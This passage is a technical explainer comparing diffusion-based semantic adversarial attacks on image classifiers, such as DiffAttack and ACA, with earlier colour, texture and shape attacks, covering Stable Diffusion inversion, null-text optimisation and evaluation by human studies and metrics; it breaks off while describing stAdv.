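# Semantic adversarial attacks on image classifiers made with diffusion models: DiffAttack, ACA and related methods compared

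## What are semantic adversarial images, and what does a diffusion model contribute?

A semantic adversarial image is a picture with colours, textures or shapes altered so that an image classifier misidentifies the object but people still recognise it. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels can mislead such networks, and most attacks since then have kept the changes tiny. Semantic attacks allow large changes, provided they look like a natural part of the scene.

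Since 2023 many of these attacks have used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Two methods from that year established the approach. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, and *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adversarial Content Attack, or ACA. Both use Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator that turns a text prompt into an image. They run the generator backwards to find a noisy starting point from which it would produce a given photograph, alter that starting point slightly, and then run the generator forwards to rebuild the picture.

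### Attacking one photograph

A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large research collection of labelled photographs, might label a photograph of a red fox in a snowy field as "red fox". ImageNet also has separate labels for kit fox, grey fox and Arctic fox. An adversarial example is an altered version of the photograph that the classifier labels as something else, such as "kit fox", even though the animal is still a red fox.

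How an attacker finds an adversarial image depends on their access to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Repeated small steps that increase the error are usually enough to fool it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights or gradients. They can either query the target with many trial images and learn from its outputs, or build the image on a different classifier, called the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target. An image that does so is said to transfer.

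Transfer often fails because an image can exploit quirks that only the surrogate has. In the DiffAttack experiments, the standard pixel attack MI-FGSM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero. On the same images, accuracy was 19.9% for VGG-19, a network of the same broad family, and 67.3% for ViT-B, which has a quite different architecture.

MI-FGSM belongs to the older and larger family of $L_p$-bounded attacks. Write $x$ for the photograph, $y$ for its true label, $f$ for the classifier and $J$ for its error. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

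$$\max_{\delta}\; J(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

With $p=\infty$, the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each pixel value separately. A common choice is 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, which gives the fox a faint speckle. Anyone can check this limit, and defenders can train a classifier on examples that obey it. They can also remove much of the speckle by smoothing the image before classification. A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues point to bounded perturbations that viewers can see despite their small numerical size.

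An unrestricted attack drops the limit on pixel distance. It may make the snow slightly bluer, as it would look after sunset, or change how the fur lies. Every pixel might change by 40 levels without the picture looking odd to anyone. A much smaller change around the eyes could look wrong at once, and pixel distance would not show which of the two pictures looked wrong.

### When does an altered photograph count?

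Papers on unrestricted attacks long described their goal loosely. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on people, supply a formal definition. It starts from a photograph $x$ that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier $f$ already gets right. The attacker turns it into $x'$ by some transformation that no $L_p$ limit on the pixels characterises. Let $h(x)$ be the label that human annotators most often give to $x$, and $R_H(x)$ their rating of how modified it looks. Then $x'$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if three conditions hold:

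$$h(x')=h(x) \qquad\text{(the label survives)}$$

$$f(x')\neq h(x') \qquad\text{(the classifier is wrong)}$$

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big|\le\Delta \qquad\text{(people do not notice, within a tolerance)}$$

The fox example shows why the label condition is needed. If the attack turns the coat grey and the classifier answers "grey fox", most people may well agree with the classifier. The attack has then changed the animal without causing an error. The opening assumptions prevent two other false successes. If the classifier were already wrong about the original photograph, an attacker could leave it untouched and report a success. And if the picture also showed a fence that counted as a correct answer, pushing the classifier from "fox" to "fence" would not be an error.

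Imperceptibility is the unusual condition. Fazlija and colleagues, who use $\Delta=0.2$ in their own analysis, compare altered pictures with the collection the originals came from, not with an ideal of photographic realism. ImageNet photographs are often old, badly lit and low in resolution, so an altered picture of a fox may share those flaws and still pass. As written, the condition concerns averages over images, so an attack could meet it even if a few pictures look plainly doctored, provided the rest are flawless. The condition is therefore a better test of a method than of any single picture.

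An $L_p$ limit bounds the measured size of the change to each image, which gives the attacker an imperfect argument that the change is invisible. Without that limit, the attack's design offers no such evidence, and the only way to find out how the images look to people is to ask them. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 participants about images from six unrestricted attacks, three of them diffusion-based. None of the attacks produced imperceptible images by their criterion.

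Some attacks, including ACA, set a numerical limit on the change in the generator's compressed representation instead of in the pixels. Fazlija and colleagues still count these attacks as unrestricted, which seems right because a small change in the compressed representation can alter much of the image.

Most papers rely on automatic measurements, which can also mislead. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images that the target classifier misclassifies, but papers differ on whether they include images it already misclassified before the attack. In the DiffAttack experiments, the classifier Inception-v3 correctly classifies 80.5% of the 1,000 unmodified test images, so an attack that did nothing would have an ASR of 19.5% if those earlier errors were included. DiffAttack images built on ResNet-50 reduce Inception-v3's accuracy to 31.0%. The ASR is therefore 69% if every error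 counts, and about 61% among the images it originally classified correctly, assuming the attack corrected none of the others.

For appearance, the two common measures are FID and LPIPS. The Fréchet Inception distance, FID, compares two sets of images. A trained network extracts features from each set, and the score is the distance between the two feature distributions, each treated as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

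$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better, but even unaltered images can score well above zero. The DiffAttack paper compares its 1,000 attacked images with the ImageNet validation set, and the untouched originals already score 57.8 against that set. LPIPS measures how far apart an altered image and its own original lie in the features of a trained network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It therefore penalises bluer snow even if people who had not seen the original would not object to it. FID has roughly the opposite weakness, since a few ruined pictures in a set of a thousand can have little effect on the score. Neither metric measures whether a person would notice the alteration, and Fazlija and colleagues cite evidence that such automatic metrics predict human perception poorly.

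### How Stable Diffusion makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels. The strongest took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train, and much of that computation went into detail that people can't see.

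Rombach and colleagues compress the picture first. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent back into pixels. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, each side of the picture shrinks by a factor of eight and each grid cell holds four numbers. A 512 by 512 pixel fox photograph, with 786,432 colour values, becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers.

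The compression mostly discards texture too fine to notice, and the speckle added by an $L_p$-bounded attack is texture of this kind. A change to the latent tends to decode into a broader change, such as a shift of tone across a patch of snow. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues subtract clean images from attacked ones and find recognisable structure in the difference, whereas pixel attacks leave high-frequency noise. They attribute this to the generator's denoising, but the compression may also contribute.

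Diffusion takes place in the latent. To make training material, one mixes the clean latent with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in proportions that depend on a time step $t$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the last step, $T$. (Some papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the same quantity.) In Stable Diffusion $T$ is 1,000, and by the figures in the ACA paper $\sqrt{\alpha_{1000}}$ is about 0.07, so almost nothing of the fox remains at that step. A network $\epsilon_\theta$, the noise predictor, receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the time step $t$ and the prompt embedding $C$, which is the list of vectors that a text encoder produces from the prompt. The network learns to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ in the mixture by minimising the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)\|_2^2$.

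A trained noise predictor can generate pictures. One starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. The original procedure adds fresh random noise at every step, so the same start leads to different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a family of procedures that need no retraining and include one with no randomness at all. Its usual name is DDIM, and a single step has two parts:

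$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C).$$

The left-hand formula estimates the finished latent by subtracting the estimated noise. The right-hand formula adds back slightly less noise than was removed, so that the next step can produce a better estimate. A sampler can use as few as 20 or 50 of the 1,000 time steps, with $t-1$ then meaning the next lower step it uses. Song and colleagues report that this produces good images 10 to 50 times faster than the original procedure.

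For an attacker, DDIM's determinism matters more than its speed. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) explains that the starting latent uniquely determines the image when the prompt and settings are fixed. A small change to the latent therefore has a definite effect on the image, which the attacker can trace with gradients. The same holds for the text conditioning. The optimisation method in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) depends on the DDIM map being differentiable with respect to its conditioning input.

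### Guidance by the prompt

Left to itself the noise predictor follows the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, described. During training they replace the description with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time the network makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

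$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big).$$

In Stable Diffusion, $\varnothing$ is the null-text embedding, the vectors for an empty prompt. The guidance scale $w$ sets the strength of guidance. At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, $w = 1$ gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5. Ho and Salimans assign 0 to the ordinary conditional prediction, so their $w$ is one less than the one here. Stronger guidance makes the image match the prompt more closely but reduces variety, which the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes as actively moving away from the unguided prediction.

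### What the attention maps hold

The prompt enters the noise predictor through cross-attention. At several layers the network turns each image location into a query vector and each token of the prompt (a word or part of one) into a key vector. It then scores every pair for how well they match. The network has self-attention layers as well, which match image locations with each other. *FlexEdit* (2024), an image-editing method, gives compact formulas for the two maps. With $Q_z$ for the queries from the image, $K_C$ for the keys from the prompt, $K_z$ for the keys from the image and $d$ for the length of these vectors,

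$$A^{\text{cross}}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_zK_C^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad A^{\text{self}}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_zK_z^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The softmax makes every entry positive and each row sum to 1. If a layer works on a 16 by 16 grid and the prompt has eight tokens, the cross-attention map has 256 rows and 8 columns. The column for "fox", reshaped into a 16 by 16 square, is a rough heat map of where the fox is. The self-attention map has 256 rows and 256 columns, and the row for a spot on the fox's back shows which other spots the network treats as related to it.

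Image editing methods used these maps before attacks did. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) builds on the observation that the layout of a generated picture depends on its cross-attention maps. Copying them from one generation into another with a changed prompt replaces an object but keeps the composition. Papers differ on what self-attention captures. The DiffAttack paper treats self-attention as encoding structure and cross-attention as encoding semantics. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Concept Adaptive Blending for High-Fidelity Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2025) cites analyses in which self-attention captures local colour and texture as well as arrangement and shape. If those analyses are right, an attack that holds self-attention fixed probably limits changes to the fox's colour and texture as well as its outline.

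### Running the generator backwards

The process above generates pictures from noise, but the attacker starts with a photograph and needs a noisy latent from which the generator will reproduce it. To look for one, DDIM inversion uses the noise that the network itself would predict. Adding random noise to $z_0$ with the training formula does not give such a latent. *MDP* (2023), an editing framework that compares several inversion methods, notes that nothing guarantees a faithful reconstruction from random noise.

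The algebra is easier after a change of variables that Song and colleagues also use. Divide the latent by its signal strength to get $u_t=z_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and let $s_t=\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$ be the ratio of noise to signal. A DDIM step then reads

$$u_{t-1}=u_t+(s_{t-1}-s_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C).$$

This is the Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, and one can follow a differential equation in either direction. An exact reversal of the step from $t+1$ to $t$ would need the noise prediction at $z_{t+1}$, which is the very latent one is trying to find. DDIM inversion uses the prediction at $z_t$ in its place:

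$$u_{t+1}=u_t+(s_{t+1}-s_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C).$$

For the fox the procedure runs as follows.

1. Encode the photograph to get $z_0$.
2. Write a prompt, or let a captioning model write one, and convert it to the embedding $C$. "A red fox in the snow" will do. DiffAttack simply uses the name of the category.
3. Give $z_0$ to the noise predictor and use its answer in the inversion formula to get $z_1$, a slightly noisier latent.
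4. Repeat from $z_1$, then $z_2$, and store each latent on the way.
5. Stop at the chosen depth. ACA goes all the way to $z_T$. DiffAttack, with a schedule of 20 steps, takes only 5 of them.

The depth of noising affects what an attacker can change, because the diffusion model sets a picture's layout early in denoising and its fine detail late. An attacker who starts from a lightly noised latent of a fox photo, for example, can still change the fox's coat but cannot easily move the fox.

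The substitution of $z_t$ for $z_{t+1}$ costs an error at each step of

$$(s_{t+1}-s_t)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_{t+1})-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big),$$

leaving out the time and prompt arguments. If the steps are short the two predictions nearly agree, and without guidance the accumulated error is negligible in practice. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, showed that strong guidance spoils this.

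### Why guidance breaks the reconstruction, and the repair

Inverting with strong guidance can amplify the inversion error. The guided prediction is $w$ times the conditional prediction minus $(w-1)$ times the empty-prompt prediction. At $w=7.5$, the error therefore contains 7.5 times the change in the conditional prediction between neighbouring latents, minus 6.5 times the change in the empty-prompt prediction. These terms cancel only to the extent that both predictions change in the same way. Mokady and colleagues found visual artefacts, as well as noise vectors that no longer looked like Gaussian noise and were therefore poor starting points for further editing.

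So they invert with $w=1$, which gives a cleaner path, and turn guidance up only for the way back. Now the two directions disagree for a different reason. On the way up each step used $\epsilon_\theta(C)$, and on the way down it uses $\tilde\epsilon_\theta$. The difference is

$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_\theta(C)=(w-1)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(C)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big).$$

At the default scale, a gap of 0.02 between the two predictions throws the noise estimate off by 0.13, so the next step starts from the wrong latent. This error doesn't matter in ordinary generation, which has no original image to reproduce, but here it changes the fox's face in the reconstruction.

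Their repair, null-text optimisation, leaves the network and the prompt alone and adjusts the empty prompt. The embedding $\varnothing$ is only a list of numbers, and through guidance it has a large influence on the result. Let $z_0^*,\dots,z_T^*$ be the latents stored during inversion at $w=1$. Start denoising from $\bar z_T=z_T^*$ at $w=7.5$, and at each step look for the null-text embedding that brings the next latent back onto the stored path:

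$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\big\|\,z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\varnothing_t,C)\,\big\|_2^2 .$$

The second term is the result of one guided DDIM step from $\bar z_t$. After a few gradient updates, the method takes that step with the tuned embedding to get $\bar z_{t-1}$, then uses $\varnothing_t$ as the initial value for $\varnothing_{t-1}$. Each optimisation starts from the latent the previous one reached, not the ideal one, so later embeddings can correct errors left by earlier ones. The output is the noisy latent and one embedding per step.

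After 500 updates in total, Mokady and colleagues reconstructed 100 captioned photographs almost as well as the autoencoder allows. They found the quality already high after 250 updates, which took about a minute on an A100 graphics card. Using a single embedding for all the steps did markedly worse. Tuning the prompt embedding instead reconstructed the photographs about as well but made them hard to edit afterwards. No choice of embedding can restore detail that the encoder has discarded, so an attack of this kind slightly alters the picture of the fox even before making any adversarial change.

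*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) helps explain what null-text optimisation achieves. For denoising to retrace the inversion path, the two noise predictions must match. The simplest way to make them match is to replace the empty prompt's embedding with that of the actual prompt, which the method does without any optimisation. On this view, null-text optimisation largely neutralises guidance for the original photograph. Some applications don't need such an exact reconstruction. In the editing experiments of *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024), plain DDIM inversion and null-text inversion both gave effective edits. An attacker needs a more exact reconstruction than an editor, because a viewer might notice any unintended difference from the photograph.

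### Where an attacker can intervene

Chen and colleagues justify ACA's use of a generator by treating natural images as a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Most directions away from the fox photograph lead off this surface, towards static. A generator trained on millions of photographs has learned roughly where the surface lies, so an attacker who adjusts its latents should get another plausible picture, and can change colour, texture and shape together. Chen and colleagues even claim that the framework inherently guarantees photorealism.

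That claim is too strong, given how participants in the SCOOTER study rated diffusion-based attacks. Realism also doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. Pictures of grey foxes are natural images too and lie close by on the same surface, and a generator that can keep the picture realistic can also draw a realistic grey fox. Something else has to keep the animal a red fox, such as the prompt, an extra penalty or a cap on the size of the change.

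Most work has gone into changing the **noisy latent**, and both DiffAttack and ACA do this. Because both also tune null-text embeddings, it is easy to mistake those for the thing under attack. They are not. The embeddings serve to rebuild the photograph, and the adversarial change goes into the latent, at partial depth in DiffAttack and at $z_T$ in ACA. The ACA paper gives its reason: the null-text embeddings secure the quality of the reconstruction and the prompt embedding secures its meaning, so it is better to leave both alone. The difficulty is the gradient. To learn how the classifier's error depends on $z_T$, one has to multiply through every denoising step,

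$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_T}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T},$$

and each factor requires a backward pass through a large network. Chen and colleagues found that storing the whole chain overflowed memory, and ACA replaces the product of the denoising factors with a constant. DiffAttack's shallow inversion keeps the chain short.

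The **prompt embedding** is the natural thing to change when editing an image, and the gradient reaches it by the same route. Changing it alters the picture's meaning, which keeps results realistic but gives little control over any one region. DiffAttack tested this approach but switched to perturbing the latent because the text-based images transferred poorly.

An attacker usually uses **attention maps** indirectly, adding a term to the objective that depends on them and letting the gradient change the latent, rather than overwriting the maps. DiffAttack has two such terms. One spreads the cross-attention for the object's name evenly over the image, and the other keeps self-attention close to its original state.

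An attack can also add a little of the classifier's gradient to the latent at **each denoising step**. This closely resembles classifier guidance, an older technique for improving generated images in which a classifier's gradient steers sampling towards the desired category. Ho and Salimans remarked that classifier guidance could be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier, and this concern was part of their case for guidance without a classifier. The attack reverses the gradient's sign to steer sampling away from "red fox", with the aim of fooling the classifier.

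The option that needs the least compute leaves out diffusion. The attacker encodes the fox, changes **the encoder's latent** $z_0$ directly, and decodes the result. This requires no inversion or null-text tuning, and the gradient passes through the decoder alone. But because no denoising follows the change, the noise predictor can't move the altered latent towards natural images before it is decoded.

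## How did earlier attacks change colour, texture and attributes?

The unrestricted attacks of 2018 to 2022 alter photographs without diffusion models. Most use one kind of change, chosen in advance, such as a colour shift or a slight warping of outlines, and search for a version of it that fools the classifier. Some search at random and need only the classifier's outputs. Others follow gradients and need the weights of the target or a surrogate.

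### Shifting every hue at once

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced what Fazlija and colleagues describe as the first colour-based unrestricted attack, usually abbreviated SAE. The attack is based on the shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name unfamiliar objects by their shape more than by other features. People should therefore still recognise an object after its colours change, and a good classifier should too.

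SAE converts the picture from red, green and blue (RGB) to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from 0 to 1 and back to the start. Saturation measures colourfulness, and value is the largest of the three RGB components. The attack adds one number to every hue and another to every saturation:

$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,0,1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V .$$

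The attack chooses the hue shift $\delta_H$ and the saturation shift $\delta_S$ by random search. In trial $i$ of at most $N=1000$, counting from zero, $\delta_H$ can fall anywhere on the colour wheel, while $\delta_S$ must lie between $-i/N$ and $i/N$. The search therefore tries small saturation changes before large ones, and it stops at the first image that the classifier gets wrong. Hosseini and Poovendran shift all pixels by the same amounts because separate random shifts would look like noise. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and the first random hue shift fooled the classifier on more than 14% of the pictures.

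One pixel shows what this does to pixel distance. Take a spot on the fox's coat with RGB values (200, 100, 50) on the scale from 0 to 255. Its value is 200, its saturation is $(200-50)/200=0.75$, and its hue is

$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{100-50}{200-50}\approx 0.056,$$

an orange. Now add $\delta_H=1/3$ and leave saturation and value alone. The new hue is 0.389, a green. The largest component must still be 200 and the smallest 50, and a shift of exactly one third simply moves the three numbers round, which gives (50, 200, 100). The change is $\delta=(-150,+100,+50)$, so

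$$\|\delta\|_\infty=150,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{150^2+100^2+50^2}\approx 187 .$$

The common limit of 8 levels allows each colour component to change by at most 8, so the $L_2$ change of a single pixel cannot exceed $8\sqrt3\approx 13.9$. This pixel's changes are about 19 and 13 times those maximums. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any component in the picture, so one such pixel puts the whole photograph over the limit.

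A hue shift can change each of a pixel's RGB values by at most the difference between the largest and smallest of them, so vivid colours can change a lot while greys barely change. In a photo of a fox on snow, for example, a hue shift can turn the fox green but leave the snow white, because a snow pixel of (240, 242, 245) can change by no more than 5 levels per channel.

Most people would still call the recoloured animal a fox, but few would take the photograph for an ordinary one. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, object that people can easily tell SAE's images from real ones. Keeping the value component fixed doesn't keep perceived brightness constant. Under the weighting used for standard-definition television, the orange pixel has a brightness of about 124 and the green one about 144. The shape bias also fails when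 colour distinguishes the categories. A saturation shift of −0.75 turns the orange pixel light grey (200, 200, 200) and may change the fox's true label.

### One colour mapping for the whole picture

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, replaced SAE's two random numbers with a flexible mapping that gradients can optimise. Their attack, ReColorAdv, applies a single function $f$ to the colour of every pixel:

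$$(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\to\;(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

Two pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. Edges and shading stay in place, so Laidlaw and Feizi argue that viewers tolerate a larger change than they would if each pixel changed separately. To represent $f$, they place a grid of points in the three-dimensional colour space and give each point its own output colour. A colour that falls between grid points is mapped to a weighted average of the outputs at the eight surrounding points.

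Two constraints keep the picture plausible. No colour may move further than a set amount along any axis of the colour space, and neighbouring colours must move in similar ways. ReColorAdv enforces the cap by clipping and turns the smoothness requirement into a penalty:

$$\min_f\; \mathcal{L}_{adv}(f,x)+\lambda\sum_{g_j}\sum_{g_k\in\mathcal N(g_j)}\big\|(f(g_j)-g_j)-(f(g_k)-g_k)\big\|_2 .$$

Here the $g_j$ are the grid points, $\mathcal N(g_j)$ are the neighbours of $g_j$, and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ falls as a wrong label's score rises relative to the right label's. If the mapping lightens green, it should lighten yellow-green as well.

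Laidlaw and Feizi work mainly in CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The same attack in RGB left bright green artefacts. They also tried HSV but found its conversion from RGB hard to differentiate, and the attack relies on gradients. The mapping does not distinguish between objects, so if a rusty gate behind the fox is the same orange as its coat, the gate changes colour too.

 

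Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, introduced ACE, which bends a curve that turns each input level of a colour channel into an output level, much as a photo editor does. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal pieces and give piece $i$ a rise of $\theta_i$. A level $x_k$ in piece $k$ becomes

$$F_\theta(x_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\theta_i+\big(K x_k-(k-1)\big)\,\theta_k,\qquad 0\le\theta_i\le1,\quad \sum_i\theta_i=1 .$$

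With four pieces and rises of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, a level of 0.4 lies 60% of the way through the second piece and becomes $0.1+0.6\times0.4=0.34$. If all the rises equal $1/K$, the image doesn't change. The rises can't be negative, so a lighter level never ends up below a darker one. Because the rises sum to 1, black stays black and full intensity stays full.

ACE minimises the classifier's margin for the true label plus a penalty on distance from the unchanged picture, $\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-1/K)^2$. Zhao and colleagues use 64 pieces and up to 500 gradient steps, which takes about 2 seconds per image on a Tesla P100 graphics card. A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), presents direct control through the filter's parameters as the advantage over earlier colour attacks, which need extra constraints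 on the pixels.

### Choosing colours to suit the object

Applying a single colour mapping to the whole image can give a lawn or a face an unrealistic colour. Three attacks address this by treating parts of the image differently or by borrowing colours from real scenes.

Bhattad and colleagues' attack, cAdv, uses a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs. The attack keeps a picture's lightness but discards its colours. The network then recolours the picture using hints, which are a few patches of known colour, and a mask that marks where the hints belong. The attack uses gradients to adjust the hints and the mask until the recoloured picture fools the classifier. Altering the network's weights instead was easier, but the colours looked unrealistic. They were often colours typical of the target category, such as green spread over a picture meant to be classified as "golf cart".

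cAdv uses the colouring network to distinguish objects that come in many colours from those that come in few. For every pixel, the network outputs a probability for each possible colour. The entropy of these probabilities is low when they are concentrated on a few colours, as for a grey road, and high when they are spread over many, as for an umbrella. Bhattad and colleagues sort the picture's colours into eight clusters and take the initial hints from the four with the lowest average entropy, which keeps those parts close to their true colours. They settled on 50 hints. With 500, it was hard to match all the hints and fool the classifier at once, and the colours often became unrealistic again.

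*ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) does not use gradients. It divides the image with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a type of object or surface, and singles out four types on which people would notice a strange colour: people, vegetation, sky and water. The attack works in Lab, a colour space with one axis for lightness, an $a$ axis from green to red and a $b$ axis from blue to yellow. It leaves lightness and the colours of people unchanged, keeps vegetation on the green and yellow sides of the $a$ and $b$ axes, and keeps sky and water on the green and blue sides. Everything else can take any colour.

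Within these ranges, ColorFool draws colour shifts at random, scales them by $n/N$ in trial $n$ of $N$, and stops once the classifier gets the image wrong. The growing scale serves the same purpose as SAE's widening range of saturation. But neither a fox nor snow is on the list of four, so ColorFool's rules allow it to turn both purple.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, replaced the short list with a library. Their attack, NCF, draws on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every region has a label. For each of 150 types of region the library holds 20 sets of colour distributions found in real pictures. NCF segments the photograph, picks a distribution at random for each type of region present, and blends them in proportion to area into one target distribution $H$. A linear map then moves the photograph's colours towards the target:

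$$x'=T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^{\top}=\Sigma_H .$$

The vectors $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ are the average colours of the photograph and the target, and the matrices $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ describe how the colours vary around those averages. Many $3\times3$ matrices $T$ would satisfy the second equation. NCF uses the one that moves colours as little as possible, which is the solution to an optimal transport problem. It applies the same $T$ to every pixel, so two regions of the same colour receive the same new colour, as in ReColorAdv, even though the library works region by region.

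NCF combines both kinds of search. It tries 50 random colour combinations on a surrogate classifier and keeps the most damaging one. It then uses gradients to refine $T$ in 15 steps, with no entry moving by more than 0.2. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result.

### Measuring colour change as people see it

PerC-AL is only partly like these colour attacks. It can change each pixel independently, as an $L_p$-bounded attack does, but it measures the change by perceptual colour distance. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, illustrate the reason for this measure with a patch of solid green, RGB (15, 240, 15), where random noise of up to 15 levels is visible in the green channel but not in the blue channel.

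Their measure is CIEDE2000, a standard formula for the difference between two colours:

$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\Big)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}} .$$

The three differences are in lightness, chroma (strength of colour) and hue. The weights $S_L$, $S_C$, $S_H$ and $R_T$ come from large studies of human vision. PerC-AL computes this distance at every pixel and minimises the $L_2$ norm of the results.

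PerC-AL alternates between two kinds of gradient step. If the classifier still gives the right label, the step increases the classifier's error. If the image already fools the classifier, the step reduces the colour difference, which may bring the right label back. The image crosses the boundary between right and wrong labels many times, and PerC-AL returns the successful version with the smallest colour difference. A slower variant, PerC-C&W, combines both aims in one objective. At its largest search budget, it produced a larger average $L_2$ change in RGB than the ordinary C&W attack (1.22 against 0.92), but a smaller perceptual colour distance (67.8 against 114.4), which is a measure closer to human vision.

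### Borrowing texture and bending shape

For texture, Bhattad and colleagues adapted a technique that repaints photographs in the style of famous paintings. Their attack, tAdv, takes the texture from another photograph. It feeds both pictures to VGG-19, a trained classifier, and compares them through Gram matrices:

$$G_{ij}^{m,n}=\sum_p f^{m}_{i,p}\;\mathcal U f^{n}_{j,p} .$$

Here $f^m_{i,p}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $p$ in layer $m$, and $\mathcal U$ enlarges the coarser map of the next layer $n$ to the same size. The sum over positions records which features occur together but not where, which is a workable description of texture. The attack uses gradients to change the pixels of the victim image so that its Gram matrices approach those of the other photograph and the classifier's output moves towards the target label.

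The objective does not keep the picture's content close to the original, so plausibility depends on the choice of texture and on stopping early. Bhattad and colleagues take the texture from a photograph of the target category, choosing the photograph whose features are closest to those of the victim image. Their main experiments run a single round of 14 optimisation steps. When the texture was chosen at random, the changes were plainly visible. If the target is "kit fox", however, the best source is a kit fox that already looks much like the red fox. The attack then makes the red fox's coat look more like a real kit fox's.

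Shape attacks leave colours alone and move pixels. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, point out that shifting a whole photograph by one pixel produces a large $L_2$ distance even though it looks the same. Their attack, stAdv, gives each pixel $p$ of the new image a displacement $(\Delta u^{(p)},\Delta v^{(p)})$ that tells where in the original to fetch its colour. If the spot falls between pixels, the colour is a weighted average of the four around it. An optimiser adjusts the displacements by gradients, with a penalty for neighbours that move differently:

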